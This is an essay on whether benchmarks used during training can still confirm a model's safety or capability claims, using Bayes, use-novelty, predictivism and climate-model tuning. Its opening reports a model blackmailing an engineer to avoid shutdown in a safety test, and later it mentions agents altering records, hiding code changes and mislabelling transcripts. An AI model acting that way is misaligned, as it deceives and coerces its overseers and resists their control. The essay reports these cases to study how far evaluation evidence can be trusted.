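# Whether benchmarks used during training can confirm a model's safety or capability claims

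## How a benchmark enters a model's development, and what its score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted a way to check the large promises of artificial intelligence researchers. Entrants received public data for a concrete problem, and an evaluator scored their systems on data the systems had not seen. Developers now cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is capable or safe. They also use benchmarks during development to train and tune the model and to choose among versions of it. Whether a score can still serve as evidence after such use is an old question in the philosophy of science, and it matters to anyone who has to decide how far to trust a model.

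In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety test made of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model acting on its own could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in the test. A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), adds that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and one other released model, Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios built like those in the test, but did not train later models on them. Haiku 4.5's perfect score may therefore mean that it has learned to avoid harmful means to its goals, or only that it has learned what to do in stories like these.

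### Data sets and stages of training

Training fits a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to examples. A flexible enough model can memorize those examples, so developers set others aside to test how it handles new ones. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, describes the usual division into three sets. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the parameters. Developers score intermediate versions on the validation set and use the results to choose settings, or to stop training when the validation score starts to fall. They keep the test set for one measurement of the final model. If they use it earlier to decide how to configure the next attempt, it becomes an implicit part of training, even though no algorithm fitted parameters to it. A held-out test set in the strict sense is evaluation data that influenced neither the model's training nor the choice among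 models.

Practice has been looser than this. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

Benchmark material can enter a language model at each stage of training. In pretraining, which produces a base model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the web. Nobody outside the developer, and often nobody inside, knows exactly what that text contains. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as documents written for the purpose or chat transcripts that demonstrate good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces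 responses, a grader assigns each a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-reward responses more likely. The grader can be another model or a program that checks answers.

The data, objective and procedure make up a training recipe. Lones distinguishes evaluating a general approach from evaluating one trained instance, and this distinction also matters for claims about language models. The claims "this recipe tends to produce honest models" and "this model is honest" need different evidence, and one score is rarely enough to establish both.

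### Five uses of a benchmark during development

1. The benchmark's own items enter the training data. A developer may put them there, or a web crawl may sweep them up unnoticed, which researchers call contamination. Pretraining cannot have contaminated Haiku 4.5 in this way, since it took place before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios.

2. The developer trains on the tested task, with material of the same kind as the benchmark but without its items. Anthropic had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas with the structure of the blackmail test.

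3. Scores select a checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training), a prompt or a setting. Image researchers long used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, to search for promising network designs, which they then scaled up for the much larger ImageNet.

4. Results guide the designers' next idea. After the blackmail results, Anthropic's researchers noticed that nearly all the reinforcement learning meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted of chats without tools, and they added tool definitions to it. Here no test item reaches the training data and no program picks a winner. The information travels through people's judgment, which makes this use hard to log and harder to measure.

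5. The benchmark sets a grader or a pass threshold. Suppose developers adjust a judge model until its verdicts match the benchmark's scoring rule, then let it hand out rewards. The benchmark's standard of a good answer now shapes the model even if its items never do. A threshold has a similar weakness: a pass mark of 90% means little if the developers settled on it after seeing their model reach 92%.

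One benchmark can be used in several of these ways. For Haiku 4.5, the blackmail test served at least as a template for training material and as a guide for the designers.

### What a score is taken to show

People can cite the same perfect score on a blackmail test as evidence for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the model blackmailed nobody in these runs. A stronger one is that it would do as well on new scenarios from the same source. A still stronger one is that it has a general disposition to behave this way or, for a capability test, a general ability. The strongest is that it will behave acceptably in deployment.

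Freiesleben and Zezulka take from educational and psychological testing a method for sorting out such claims, the argument-based account of validity. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A the additional assumptions, and I the inference somebody wants to draw. Validity here belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. The method has four steps. A researcher first states the intended inference, including its scope. Next come the conditions under which each part of it would hold, and then the evidence for and against those conditions. In the last step the researcher cuts the inference down to what the evidence supports and, if need be, starts again.

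A claim about these runs alone requires only that the scoring was correct. It holds even if the model had memorised every answer, because the model still gave those answers.

The step to new items from the same source is what Freiesleben and Zezulka call a generalization inference. The benchmark yields an empirical error, the average over its n items of the discrepancy ℓ between the model's output f(x) and the correct answer y:

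R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over an unlimited supply of items from the same distribution. The error measured on the benchmark estimates this well if the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from that distribution, and there are enough of them. Training on the items destroys the independence between data and model. Selecting models by their benchmark scores weakens it gradually, and researchers may then need a larger sample for the same precision. Training on the tested task, but not on the items themselves, can leave the inference from benchmark error to expected error largely intact, because a model trained on blackmail dilemmas may well handle new ones too. Such training instead weakens the next inference, from performance on the task to a broader claim about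 the model's safety or capability.

A general ability is a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. To infer one from a benchmark score, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that performance hold up on other relevant benchmarks (extrapolation) and that the tasks, data and metric capture what the ability consists in (conceptualization). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a test for part of this. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a geography quiz. If all benchmarks correlate equally well, the scores may reflect a general skill at benchmarks rather than anything specific to mathematics. Some benchmark builders make no claim about underlying competence. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026),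 for example, presents its scores only as observed performance.

Deployed models meet situations that no benchmark sampled. *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's original report on the blackmail test, called its exact scenarios unlikely but possible in the real world. After scores on that test improved, an Anthropic follow-up described agents in simulated deployments that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. A score showing no blackmail would have given little warning of any of these. Anthropic concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic autonomous action. Choosing whether to release a model also requires a decision rule, and Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this choice as a separate inference. They say the rule must reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat subgroups fairly and have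 no bad systemic effects.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark on which a model assigns photographs to 1,000 classes. Its error rates are meant to reflect error rates on image classification in general. But when researchers rebuilt the evaluation set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed mainly to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected. About a fifth of the original images also have more than one plausible label, and the metric counts an answer as correct if any of its five guesses matches the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer" along with "tiger" and "shovel" gets full marks, while one that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier can fail. However, the models kept their order on the rebuilt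 set, and largely on other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the inference to absolute error rates but accept a narrower one about which models are better than others.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects the view that validity is a matter of inferences, and holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he and others object that the inferential account spreads validity over so many considerations that it becomes impossible to tell where anyone has established it. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary. The inferential account is more practical for judging what a benchmark can support after it has been used in development, because it makes explicit the assumption that each use threatens.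 The objection has some force where researchers leave these assumptions unexamined, as they often do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Confirmation and Bayes' rule

The validity framework sorts claims by what they assume, but it does not quantify how much a given score should change anyone's belief. Philosophers use the concept of confirmation for that, and *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) draws two distinctions within it.

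Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises confidence in it. Absolute confirmation requires that confidence end up above some threshold. A safety score can easily raise confidence that a model is safe but leave that confidence below the threshold. Confirmation is comparative when it favours a hypothesis over one named rival, and non-comparative when it favours the hypothesis over everything else that might be true.

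Bayes' rule in odds form connects these ideas. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H|E) / P(¬H|E) = P(E|H) / P(E|¬H) × P(H) / P(¬H)

The odds on a hypothesis H after the evidence equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if H is true divided by how probable it is if H is false. A ratio above 1 means incremental confirmation, but absolute confirmation also depends on the prior odds.

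Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claim that a model avoids harmful means to its goals in general has a 25% probability before testing, or odds of 1 to 3. A model for which the claim is true gets a perfect score on a test like Anthropic's with probability 0.9, and an unrestrained model does so with probability 0.1. If nobody trained the model on anything resembling the test, and lack of restraint is the only serious way for the claim to be false, the likelihood ratio for a perfect score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A perfect score then raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

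Now suppose the developer did train on similar scenarios. The model might then be narrowly trained, behaving well in this type of story and nowhere else, and such a model would also pass with probability 0.9. Suppose this possibility accounts for five eighths of the probability that H is false, and the unrestrained model accounts for the rest. Then P(E|¬H) = 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. The odds become 1 to 2, which leaves H at about 33%. The score still favours H over the unrestrained model by 9 to 1, but it doesn't distinguish H from the narrowly trained one. If a release required 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the score would be insufficient with or without this training, because reaching those odds from a prior of 1 to 3 takes a likelihood ratio of 57.

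The example holds the prior fixed to isolate the effect of the test. Training on similar scenarios might also have made the model better in general, and a developer with independent reason to think so should start from higher odds.

The weak point of any such calculation is P(E|¬H), because it averages over all the ways H could be false, and the example included at most two. Steele and Werndl use the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true. Including it requires an estimate of how probable a perfect score is for a model that fails in some way nobody has described. Climate scientists disagree about whether even a rough estimate of this kind is possible for their own models. Without one, evidence can still favour one named hypothesis over another, but we can't determine how much it should raise overall confidence in either.

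## The rule that evidence used to build a theory cannot confirm it

Philosophers of science have long debated the rule that evidence used to build a theory cannot also confirm it. This rule would settle many cases without any such estimate.

The worry behind the rule goes back to eighteenth-century disputes over hypotheses about unobservable things. Critics pointed out that a determined theorist could adjust such a hypothesis to fit any known facts. In the nineteenth century, John Herschel and William Whewell answered that successfully predicting something new could give people reason to trust a hypothesis. Barnes retells the most famous example in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. In 1819, Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a French Academy competition. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disk's shadow, which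 seemed absurd. Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. John Stuart Mill denied that predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means building the theory to fit the fact. He wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar".

### From unknown evidence to unused evidence

On the oldest definition, called temporal novelty, evidence is novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Votsis (2014), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, gives the rationale that nobody can shape a theory to fit unknown facts. But the definition excludes too much. Long before Einstein, astronomers knew that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not correctly predict. General relativity predicts the shift correctly, and physicists count this among the best evidence for it. It seems odd to disqualify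 that evidence because astronomers collected it before Einstein proposed the theory.

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it lay outside "the problem-situation which governed the construction of the hypothesis". Michael Gardner later noticed that Zahar had conflated two ideas, since a fact can be part of the problem a theorist is working on without being used to build the theory. The idea that survived is use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build or adjust the theory, even if people had long known about it.

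Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that, under this rule, the same evidence could support a theory for one scientist but not for another who reached it by a different route. He proposed instead that evidence confirms a theory when the theory entails it and the theory's best current rival does not. Worrall replies in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) with the example of the precession of the equinoxes, which Newton's theory and general relativity explain equally well. By Musgrave's test, the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once general relativity appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the facts had changed. Musgrave's test can show that evidence favours a theory over a rival, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence supports the theory at all.

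Use-novelty can be hard to verify. Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that it is fairly easy to find out when a scientist learned something but much harder to find out whether she used it. Even the Mercury case is in doubt. Votsis notes that historians have found two letters in which Einstein said that he took Mercury's orbit into account when choosing between versions of his theory. If he did, the standard example of unused evidence was used to select a theory, much as a validation set is used to select a model in machine learning.

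### The no-double-counting rule

Taken flatly, the ban on used evidence is too strict. Worrall imagines a nineteenth-century physicist who accepts that light is a wave but does not know the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. She shines the lamp through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D, and measures the distance X from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wave theory then gives the wavelength as

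λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Her measurement is excellent evidence for this value, even though she used it to arrive at the value. But it gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to change their mind.

Worrall concludes that there are two kinds of support. Let T be the general theory with some parameters left open, let T′ be a specific version of T with those parameters fixed, and let e be the evidence.

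- e supports T′ conditionally on T if e and T together entail T′, or come close to entailing it.
- e supports T′ unconditionally if T′ entails e and the theorist developed T′ out of T independently of e. This support also spreads to T.

The no-double-counting rule, as Steele and Werndl (2016) call it in *Model-Selection Theory*, is that data used to set a general theory's free parameters do not support the general theory itself. Those data do support the resulting version of the theory over other versions that fit them less well.

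Conditional support can be conclusive for one version of a theory without giving much reason to believe the theory itself. Some creationists hold that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. The fossils give people who already believe in that creation a very good reason to adopt this version of it, but they give nobody a reason to believe in the creation itself. The physicist with the sodium lamp reasons in the same way, but she has other evidence for the wave theory. Once she has the wavelength, she can also predict the fringes that the same lamp will produce behind a single slit. If the prediction succeeds, it supports both the wave theory and her value for the wavelength.

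Steele and Werndl give a small numerical case in which the rule works perfectly. Two model families claim to give z from x and y:

z = ax + by + c  and  z = dx + ey² + f

Each has three free parameters, so three measurements are enough to fix them. Suppose z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. The fitted models are then

z = −2x + 4y  and  z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7

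Both fitted models match all three measurements exactly, so the measurements give no reason to prefer either family. But for x = 3 and y = 4, the model without the square gives 10 and the model with the square gives about 11.1. If a fourth measurement at that point yields 10, it refutes the family with the square and supports its rival. Steele and Werndl chose this case for its simplicity, since it has no measurement error and all the fitted models have equal initial probabilities. They argue that in Bayesian terms the rule does not hold in general.

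### Ptolemy, Copernicus and the backward motion of Mars

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every so often it moves westward for a while before resuming its eastward course. Astronomers call this westward motion a retrogression, and it is the standard example in this debate.

The core claim of Ptolemy's astronomy is that the planets circle a stationary Earth. If Mars travelled on a single circle, it would always drift eastward, but observers see it periodically double back, a movement called retrogression. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore placed Mars on a smaller circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels around the main one. They chose the epicycle's size and the planet's speed to make the model double back when Mars does. Under the no-double-counting rule, the retrogressions support this version over versions with a different epicycle or none, but they do not support the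 core claim that the planets circle the Earth.

In Copernicus's theory, the Earth and Mars both go around the Sun, and the Earth moves faster on a smaller orbit. When the Earth overtakes Mars, as it regularly does, Mars appears to move backward. The theory needs no epicycle to explain this. These retrogressions therefore support the general theory that the planets circle the Sun, even though astronomers had known about them for centuries before Copernicus. They would not count as support under a temporal novelty requirement.

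Worrall adds that the same records can support a general theory unconditionally and a fitted version of it only conditionally, which matters for benchmarks too. Copernicus's general theory implies, without any adjustment, that Mars sometimes appears to move backward, so records showing that this happens support it unconditionally. To match the planet's precise positions, however, Copernicus too had to add epicycles and adjust them to the observations, so those positions support the fitted version only conditionally.

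Ptolemaic astronomers also missed a chance to cite independent evidence for their theory. Their epicycle brings Mars closest to the Earth during a retrogression, so the planet should look brightest then. Observers can confirm this for some planets with the naked eye, and nobody had used it to build the model. It would therefore have supported both the fitted version and the general theory behind it. It could not have favoured Ptolemy's theory over Copernicus's, which has the same consequence.

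The account is weak because it relies on what follows "naturally" from a theory. Copernicus's core idea does not strictly entail retrogressions, since one could add an epicycle on which Mars moves only while the Earth is overtaking it, in just the way that cancels the backward motion. Worrall calls this assumption monstrous, and few would disagree, but logic alone does not rule it out, so applying the rule takes judgment about which assumptions count as natural.

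### Why unused evidence might count for more

The case against used evidence rests on the following steps:

1. The theorist used evidence e to choose among the versions of a general theory T.
2. T has so many versions that one of them would have fitted e however e had turned out.
3. The theorist would therefore have ended up with a version that fits e whether T is true or false.
4. Evidence that is equally probable whether T is true or false leaves the odds on T unchanged.
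5. So the fit with e does not confirm T.

Step 4 applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1. Step 2 is the most open to challenge, because some theories are too rigid to fit everything. A family with three parameters can usually match any three measurements but can easily fail to match a fourth. The argument also applies only to the general theory. A procedure can guarantee that its result will fit the data without guaranteeing that a false result will fit. Deborah Mayo's criterion of severe testing depends on this difference.

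Ronald Giere used similar reasoning to argue that evidence built into a hypothesis never supports it, because the evidence had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied that a given fact either contradicts a finished hypothesis or does not. Any element of chance must be in how the theorist arrived at the hypothesis. Maher (1988) centres his account on that process in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*.

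Maher imagines a coin tossed 99 times. In one version, a person hears the results, repeats them, and adds a guess that the hundredth toss will be heads. In the other, a person writes down 100 results before the first toss, with heads as the last, and the first 99 turn out exactly as she wrote. Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses match it. When Maher asked people how probable heads was on the last toss, they said about 1/2 for the person who had heard the results and nearly 1 for the person who had predicted them.

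His explanation is that the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. In the simplest version of the calculation, a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹ (about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰). Even an observer who initially gave the predictor a one in a billion billion chance of having a reliable method should now favour the reliable method over guessing by more than 600 billion to one. The person who heard the results would have repeated them correctly with or without a reliable method, so her 99 correct answers are no evidence about the hundredth.

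Maher finds the same pattern in chemistry. Mendeleyev's 1871 periodic table contained 62 elements, and he predicted in detail three unknown elements that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until the discovery of two of them, gallium and scandium, led them to expect the third. Two extra elements added very little to the data about 62, so Maher thinks the successful predictions must have changed chemists' minds about Mendeleyev's method. Douglas and Magnus are less sure of the history, because the table also fitted a great deal of known chemistry elegantly and historians still disagree about which success persuaded people.

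Maher's argument has limits, some of which he sets out himself. If observers already know how reliable the method is, they learn nothing about it from a successful prediction. Marc Lange added a variation in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In that case, it makes little difference whether the person predicted the results or heard them first, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that Maher's analysis does not show any scientifically significant way in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

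Peter Lipton's explanation is that theorists are tempted to fudge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). A theorist who knows the result her theory must match may bend the theory to fit it and overestimate how coherent the theory remains. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight when burned, defenders of the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A theorist who doesn't know the result cannot bend her theory to fit it, so knowing that she predicted it gives some reassurance to colleagues who cannot judge the theory's coherence perfectly themselves.

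Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. An arrow in the bullseye can be evidence of good aim, but it is weak evidence if somebody drew the target around the arrow. White thinks we need to explain why the theorist picked a theory that fits the data. She may have designed it to fit, or her method of choosing theories may be good at finding true ones. The fit is evidence that her method is reliable if we know that she did not design the theory to fit, because such a design would already explain the match.

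### Strong and weak predictivism

Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theorist built the theory to fit it. Strong predictivists think prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivists think it matters because it indicates something else, such as a reliable method or a theory that wasn't fudged to fit the evidence.

The main objection to strong predictivism is that it makes the support for a theory depend on what the theorist knew and intended. Barnes notes that this would be strange in practice, since scientists would need that information to judge a theory and papers often do not report it. The objection is even stronger for computer models, because two networks with identical parameters behave identically under the same conditions, whatever data produced those parameters. If one network trained on the test and the other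 somehow reached the same parameters without it, the two would be equally safe and capable.

White nevertheless calls his own view strong predictivism. He argues that even scientists who have all the available evidence remain unsure how reliable their methods are, so successful predictions keep some value for them. But prediction is still a sign of reliability here, which makes his view hard to distinguish from a weak predictivism in which predictions always remain useful.

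Critics of weak predictivism say that it makes prediction dispensable. If a successful prediction is only a sign of some other virtue, scientists can look for that virtue directly and ignore how the theory came about. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, who treat prediction as a sign that a theorist has not overfitted the data, agree that it adds nothing once scientists can check for overfitting in another way. John Maynard Keynes made a related point in 1921: a hypothesis proposed before the data come in usually has other grounds in its favour, and those grounds are what support it, so a lucky guess made without them gains nothing from having come first.

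Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists never have perfect knowledge, and this seems right for neural networks. A developer can inspect every parameter of a model and still not know whether it memorised its training examples. While that is so, the history of a score remains useful evidence about the model, which is all that weak predictivism requires.

### The rule applied to trained models

Suppose a developer trains a network on 500 sums of three-digit numbers, then tests it on the same 500 sums, and it gets them all right. In the physicist's case, the general theory was that light is a wave. A network's design is not a comparable theory of addition, because the same design could produce many other sets of answers with different parameters. The counterpart of the general theory must instead be a claim about what the training does.

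| Part in the rule | Sodium light | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | Light is a wave | This recipe produces networks that can add |
| Free parameters | The wavelength | The network's parameters |
| Data used | Fringes behind two slits | The 500 training sums |
| Specific version | Sodium light has this wavelength | This network can add |
| Independent evidence | Fringes behind one slit | Sums that played no part in training or selection |

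Worrall restricts his account to theories that entail their evidence, whereas claims about recipes are usually statistical, so the translation is inexact. His account still shows why a perfect score on the training sums means something different for each of the two claims.

The perfect score gives almost no support to the claim about the recipe. It shows that the training could fit the examples, but a recipe that only ever produced memorising networks would have passed as well. The score can give considerable support to the claim about this particular network if the developer has separate grounds for trusting the recipe. If earlier networks from the same recipe handled new sums whenever they mastered their training sums, the perfect score is a good reason to expect the same of this one. Without such a record, the score supports the claim about the network only if we already assume that the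 recipe works, just as fossils support the creationist's account only if we already assume creationism.

If this network adds new sums correctly, that is direct evidence about this network. The support also extends to the recipe, but less readily than it extended to the wave theory, because training usually involves chance, for example in the initial parameters, and a second run may give a different network. A claim about what the recipe tends to produce therefore needs evidence from several runs.

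Developers can also use benchmark results to help choose a training recipe's settings, as when Anthropic added tool definitions to its safety training after the blackmail test. If a model trained with the new version does better on the same test, the score supports that version over the old one. Under the rule, the score does not support the more general idea behind both versions, that this kind of training makes models safe.

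Two networks trained on the same 500 sums both got them all right, but one memorised the answers and the other learned how to add. Under the rule, neither score counts as confirmation, because both networks used the sums in training. The rule is right about the evidence, since a perfect score was certain for either network, but it doesn't distinguish the network that can add from the one that can't. An observer can find out which one she has by testing it on a handful of new sums. The network that learned to add will get them right, while the other will have to guess each time among roughly 1,800 possible answers.

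Under the rule, this score is not independent evidence that the second network can add, but the network may still be able to. Training a model on the test does not show that it cannot really do the task, though people sometimes infer this.

Examples used in training can also support the broader claim. Suppose a network could store only 50 answers but got all 500 training sums right. Memorising could not explain the score, so the network must have found some pattern in the sums, much as anyone can find the pattern in Lange's alternating tosses. Defenders of the rule can accept this because, as Steele and Werndl note, they often hold that fixing p parameters takes p data points and that the remaining data can confirm the theory. A large network has far more than 500 parameters, so by that count no sums are left to confirm the claim. The count is only a rough guide, because a network that could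 have memorised every answer may still have learned to add.

A third network might have been able to add before it was trained on the 500 sums. The developer used the sums in training, but the network could add without them. Worrall, in his mature view, asks whether the theory could have been reached without the evidence. Historians can only reconstruct such a route on paper, but a developer can test the checkpoint saved just before the sums entered training, or train again without them. If the earlier checkpoint answers the sums correctly, its score is unconditional evidence that it could add. Retraining is cheap for a small network and very expensive for a large language model. It also produces a different model, so the result bears more directly on the training recipe than on the model the developer wants to release.

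## When the same data may both fit a model and support it

Steele and Werndl argue that a climate scientist is not necessarily wrong to tune a model to the temperature record and then cite its fit to that record as evidence for the model, even though this breaks the no-double-counting rule. Bayes' rule compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and that comparison is the same whether or not someone also used the data to set a parameter. They distinguish ranking the fitted versions of one model family from supporting the family itself, two practices that critics of double-counting tend to conflate.

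### Two senses of double-counting

Steele and Werndl compare a family of straight lines, L, with a family of curves, Q:

L: y = αt + β + error

Q: y = αt² + β + error

The errors follow a normal distribution around zero. α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 versions. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and somebody measures y as 4, 6 and 8 at t = 1, 2 and 3. The probability of these measurements under any one version is proportional to exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of the squared differences between the version's predictions and the measurements. The line with α = 2 and β = 2 matches the measurements exactly, so S = 0 and exp(−S/2) = 1. The line with α = 1 and β = 4 predicts 5, 6 and 7, so S = 2 and exp(−S/2) is about 0.37.

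If some line in L is true and all 16 were equally probable beforehand, at about 6% each, the best one now has a probability of about 50%. Using the measurements to choose values for α and β thus also confirms some versions of L over others, which Steele and Werndl call double-counting I. Hardly anyone objects to this, and Worrall's account of conditional support allows it.

Double-counting II is the claim that the same measurements can also support L as a whole over Q. To find out, we need the probability of the evidence under each family, which is an average over the family's versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand:

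P(E|L) = Σ P(E|Lᵢ) × P(Lᵢ|L)

The scores of the 16 lines add up to about 1.98. Those of the 16 curves add up to only 0.018, because even the best curve predicts 2, 5 and 10. The measurements therefore favour L over Q by about 110 to 1, although every one of them also helped to set α and β. A single application of Bayes' rule ranks the versions and the families together, so this does not count the data twice in a harmful sense.

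The average also explains why flexibility doesn't automatically give a family an advantage. If a family has one excellent version and thousands of poor ones, the excellent one raises the average only a little, because it had only a small share of the family's probability before the data came in. Steele and Werndl report that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses a similar point to defend part of Worrall's rule. On his reading, the rule applies only where a family could have fitted any possible data equally well.

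Data used to fit a family of models can favour that family over another if its versions fit better on average, or if the versions that fit were more plausible beforehand. Steele and Werndl illustrate the second way with two sets of climate models by Reto Knutti and colleagues. The models share an uncertain quantity, the effect on climate of small airborne particles that alter clouds. Physical estimates of it centred on −1. Both sets matched the historical record with values from about −1.5 to 0.2, so the record favoured neither. If one set had needed values between −2.7 and −1, the record would have counted against it relative to the other, because the versions that fit would have been less plausible beforehand.

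### Why random error blurs fitting and testing

In the earlier example of two families with three parameters each, fitting ended after the third measurement and testing began with the fourth. The fourth, z = 10, refuted the family with the squared term, which predicted about 11.1. Fitting and testing were this clearly separated only because the example had no random error. Each measurement therefore eliminated every version that didn't match it exactly, and three measurements left one version of each family.

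With random error, no measurement rules out a version outright. A gap between 10 and 11.1 might be noise, so it is sensible to refit the family with the squared term to all four measurements. Refitting reduces that family's sum of squared gaps to 0.26, while its rival still matches all four measurements exactly. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rival's best version makes the measurements about 450,000 times as probable as the refitted version does. If the standard deviation is 1, it makes them only 1.14 times as probable. In that case, the measurement that was decisive without error barely favors the rival, and it has also changed the fitted parameters. Each later measurement will also do a little to fit the parameters and a little to test the families against each other.

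Steele and Werndl reject the proposal to set a model's parameters with some of the data and keep the rest for confirmation, because the data held back also contain information about the parameters. When measurements are noisy, using all of them gives a better estimate than using only the first few.

Scientists already use the same noisy data both to fit a model and to support it. Steele and Werndl discuss a 2007 study in which Katharine Willett and colleagues tried to explain why the air near the Earth's surface had become more humid. Human and natural influences on climate each leave a characteristic pattern of change across space and time, called a fingerprint. The researchers took the fingerprints from a climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre, then used humidity observations from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how strongly humidity responds to each influence. The best estimates of these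 strengths were 1.12 for human influences and 2.22 for natural ones, and neither 95% confidence interval included zero. Setting the human strength to zero gives a model with natural influences only. The researchers concluded from the same observations that this model could not explain the trend.

The inference is reasonable, but it can only support the larger family over the smaller one inside it. A confidence interval of this kind assumes that some version of the larger family is true, so the test can't support that family against anything else. Willett and colleagues also made no allowance for the larger family's extra parameter, which makes it easier for that family to fit the data well. Steele and Werndl expect that the larger family would still have been better supported with such an allowance, since it has only one more parameter, the data are plentiful and every version without human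 influences fits badly.

A second climate case shows how researchers can overstate such a result. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, examine work by Stone and colleagues on global temperatures from 1940 to 2005. Stone and colleagues compared 16 families of models, one for each combination of four possible influences on temperature. The intervals for the effects of greenhouse gases, sulphate emissions and volcanic particles excluded zero, while the interval for solar radiation did not. Stone and colleagues concluded that the family with only the first three influences was better than the other 15. On Steele and Werndl's analysis, the data rule out every family that lacks one or more of those three, but are still consistent with the family that includes all four.

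### Where fitted data give no support

Even if double-counting is defensible in principle, it can still go wrong in several ways. One is the problem of old evidence. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene and announces that a rich guest is the most likely killer. Her suspicion already reflects the earring and the hair, so if she then cites them as further reasons to suspect the guest, she updates twice on the same evidence. Evidence that favours a hypothesis by 9 to 1 would then appear to favour it by 81 to 1.

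A developer can avoid counting evidence twice by starting from the odds she would have given without it, though philosophers disagree about how to work out those odds. This is harder when people have already used the evidence to choose which hypotheses to take seriously. Climate scientists have presumably dropped many models that could not match the climate record. AI developers likewise drop training recipes that give poor benchmark scores, so a surviving recipe looks promising partly because of its scores. A developer can still use the scores to compare two surviving recipes, but she can't treat the survivors as if they were the only recipes there ever were and then let the same scores raise her confidence again.

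Past data may also be irrelevant to the future period of interest. Suppose the versions of a model family differ only in what they predict after a certain date. Then they all make the past data equally probable, so every likelihood ratio is 1, and the data can't be used to set the parameters or support the family. David Stainforth and colleagues hold roughly this view of long-range climate forecasts, because they concern a state of the climate that nobody has observed. Other climate scientists, such as Knutti, treat past warming as relevant.

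The same researchers also disagree about how much unknown rival models matter. Knutti and colleagues seem to think that a close match with past warming raises confidence in their models' forecasts, since the models could easily have failed to match it. Stainforth and colleagues suspect that the models leave out processes that will matter later, partly because climate models reproduce changes in temperature much better than temperatures themselves, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. If an omitted process might become important, it is hard to assign a probability to the catch-all hypothesis that some model not yet considered is correct.

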